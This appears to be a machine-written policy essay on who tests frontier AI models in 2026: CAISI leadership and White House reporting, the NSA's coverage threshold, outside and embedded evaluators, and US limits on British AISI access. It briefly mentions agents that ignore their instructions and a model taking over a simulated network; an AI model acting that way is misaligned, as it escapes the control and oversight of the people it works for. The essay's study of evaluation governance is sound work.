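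Anthropic kept cooperating despite the designation. Three months later, it gave the government access to Fable 5 before release, and at the end of June it promised still more access. By then it also had an urgent reason to make such a promise, because it wanted the export controls lifted. A company can evidently open its models to a government that is punishing it, but it may be less frank with that government, since it can keep its promises of access and still volunteer very little information.

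The government could reduce the risk by promising in writing to use test results and reduced-safeguard models only for testing, and to keep them from officials who buy AI products. The promise would need an exception for serious dangers, because officials who learn that a model can attack a power grid can't be expected to do nothing. The exception could be limited to findings about what the model can do, excluding those about what it refuses to do.

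The buyer's interest can also make testing too lenient. The former officials mention the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos for cybersecurity. A department that relies on a model has a reason to play down a flaw that would force it to stop using the model.

### The testing centre and the White House

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 it got a new director, whom the administration fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since.

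The centre's reporting line has also moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan, which The Information first reported in October, for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, former officials described a request for informal reports to a White House office, which fits this plan.

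A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, because a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it takes two weeks to reach someone who can act on it. Supporters also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

Critics fear that officials will alter or soften findings to suit the industry. The administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so it benefits when their models look safe, and also when a company it dislikes looks reckless. Its officials can also suppress test results, as Cairncross and others reportedly did when they halted the centre's public assessments in June. His office also made the request that kept new models from British testers.

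These arguments don't conflict, because CAISSI can advise the White House without letting it control what scientists write. CAISSI's scientists could sign and date their findings before the agency sends them to the White House, on the day they are ready. Officials could then disagree with a finding or classify it, but they couldn't secretly rewrite it. A fixed term for the director would also help, because April's example showed how quickly a director can lose the job, which may discourage future directors from reporting unwelcome findings.

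### The NSA's threshold and outside assessors

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. It also benefits when a model is covered, because the developer is then supposed to give the government early access. An agency that wants to see every new model has a reason to set the threshold low.

The NSA may still set it fairly, and the agency knows more about cyber attacks than almost anyone. But if the agency makes a mistake, such as counting an attack as new when criminals already use it, nobody outside the government could tell.

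The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to act as outside assessors. These centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have the staff and contracts.

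The centres would be much more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors them and would choose them as assessors. A centre that often told the NSA it was wrong might worry about losing its next contract. The Department of Energy sponsors similar centres, so Congress could give the work to one of those instead. Even an imperfect assessor would be useful, because it could catch unintentional errors, which are probably more common than deliberate ones.

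The proposal would also have NIST publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would take little effort and reveal no secrets. A regional electricity company could then check whether it qualified, and a rival of a chosen partner could check whether officials had followed the criteria.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let third-party evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

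Evaluators embedded at a company could see things that a visiting agency usually misses. An agency may get a nearly finished model for a few days, while an embedded evaluator could read the logs of a training run months earlier and ask an engineer about them. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. The evaluators may also come to like their colleagues, which makes it harder to write a damning report about them.

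| | NSA benchmark | Research centre, as proposed | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | NSA, Treasury and CISA | The same agencies, with the centre as a check | The evaluator and the company, unless a law or common standard settles it |
| Runs the test | Government staff | The centre | The evaluator, on the company's systems |
| Pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, through the Department of Defense | The company, donors or a public fund |
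| Can suppress the result | The government | The government | The company, unless the contract prevents it |
| Gains | NSA, if a strict verdict gets it early access | The centre, if its sponsor is pleased | The company, if the verdict is mild |

The lack of a common standard makes embedded evaluation easier to abuse. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. Older methods would check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. A company that wanted a good report could choose an evaluator who uses such methods.

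Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testing still has at least two roles: comparing a model's answers with classified information, which private evaluators usually can't do, and warning other parts of the government, which they have no duty to do. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for problems that show up in the company's own records, such as an agent that ignores its instructions. For that work, the most important contract terms are a right to publish without the company's approval and a ban on the company ending the contract early because of a bad report.

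### British access to American models

UK AISI answers some of the five questions better than its American counterpart. It has a much larger budget, funded by British taxpayers, and it publishes results about American models. But it can test unreleased models only if foreign companies provide them, and in September 2026 the American government intervened.

That month Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

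On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official explaining the request: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that the aim was to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

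The American reason has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in American systems, and it might leak from any additional organisation that holds it. Britain may benefit too if the Americans repair software that both countries use. The statement about existing policy could also be true even though UK AISI tested Astra early, since the Americans may have tested it first.

But a request to wait can easily become a refusal of pre-release access. If a developer gives governments a model 30 days before release and the American review takes all 30, British testers get it on release day, too late to find a flaw before customers do. The United States would also lose pre-release help from UK AISI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models. Allies may also wonder whether the NSA will use its head start to break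 into foreign systems as well as to protect American ones. No public evidence suggests that it has done so, but allies can't check.

The request came just after Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had promoted UK AISI at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This ambition gives Britain its own conflict of interest. If the institute's access to models gives Britain diplomatic influence, ministers have a reason to avoid quarrels with the companies and the US government, which control that access.

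On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The same month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident about future access but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

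### What people outside the United States can rely on

Narayan's caution seems right, because access that returned within weeks of an informal request could disappear just as quickly. No foreign government should base its safety plans on seeing every American model before release. Britain could ask for a written agreement guaranteeing a minimum testing period. The United States could still break the agreement, but would have to do so openly.

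Foreign governments have more control once a model is on sale. They can test it as customers, as the British and American testers did with Kimi K3, and they can test downloadable models without anyone's consent. The European Union can also demand documents from developers and evaluate their models under its own law. These tests come later than pre-release tests and may miss capabilities that safeguards block. Access to a model that runs on American servers can also end suddenly, as it did for Fable 5 customers in June.

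A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil can still use what UK AISI publishes. The speed at which a model took over a simulated network, for example, is a good guide to how quickly the hospital should repair its own systems, whichever country the attacker is in. The hospital should be much more careful about drawing conclusions when no official report on a model exists, because the testers may have found nothing, or they may have had no access or no permission to publish. Before relying on a model for something important, the hospital could ask the developer which government tested it, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether the testers were free to publish what they found.
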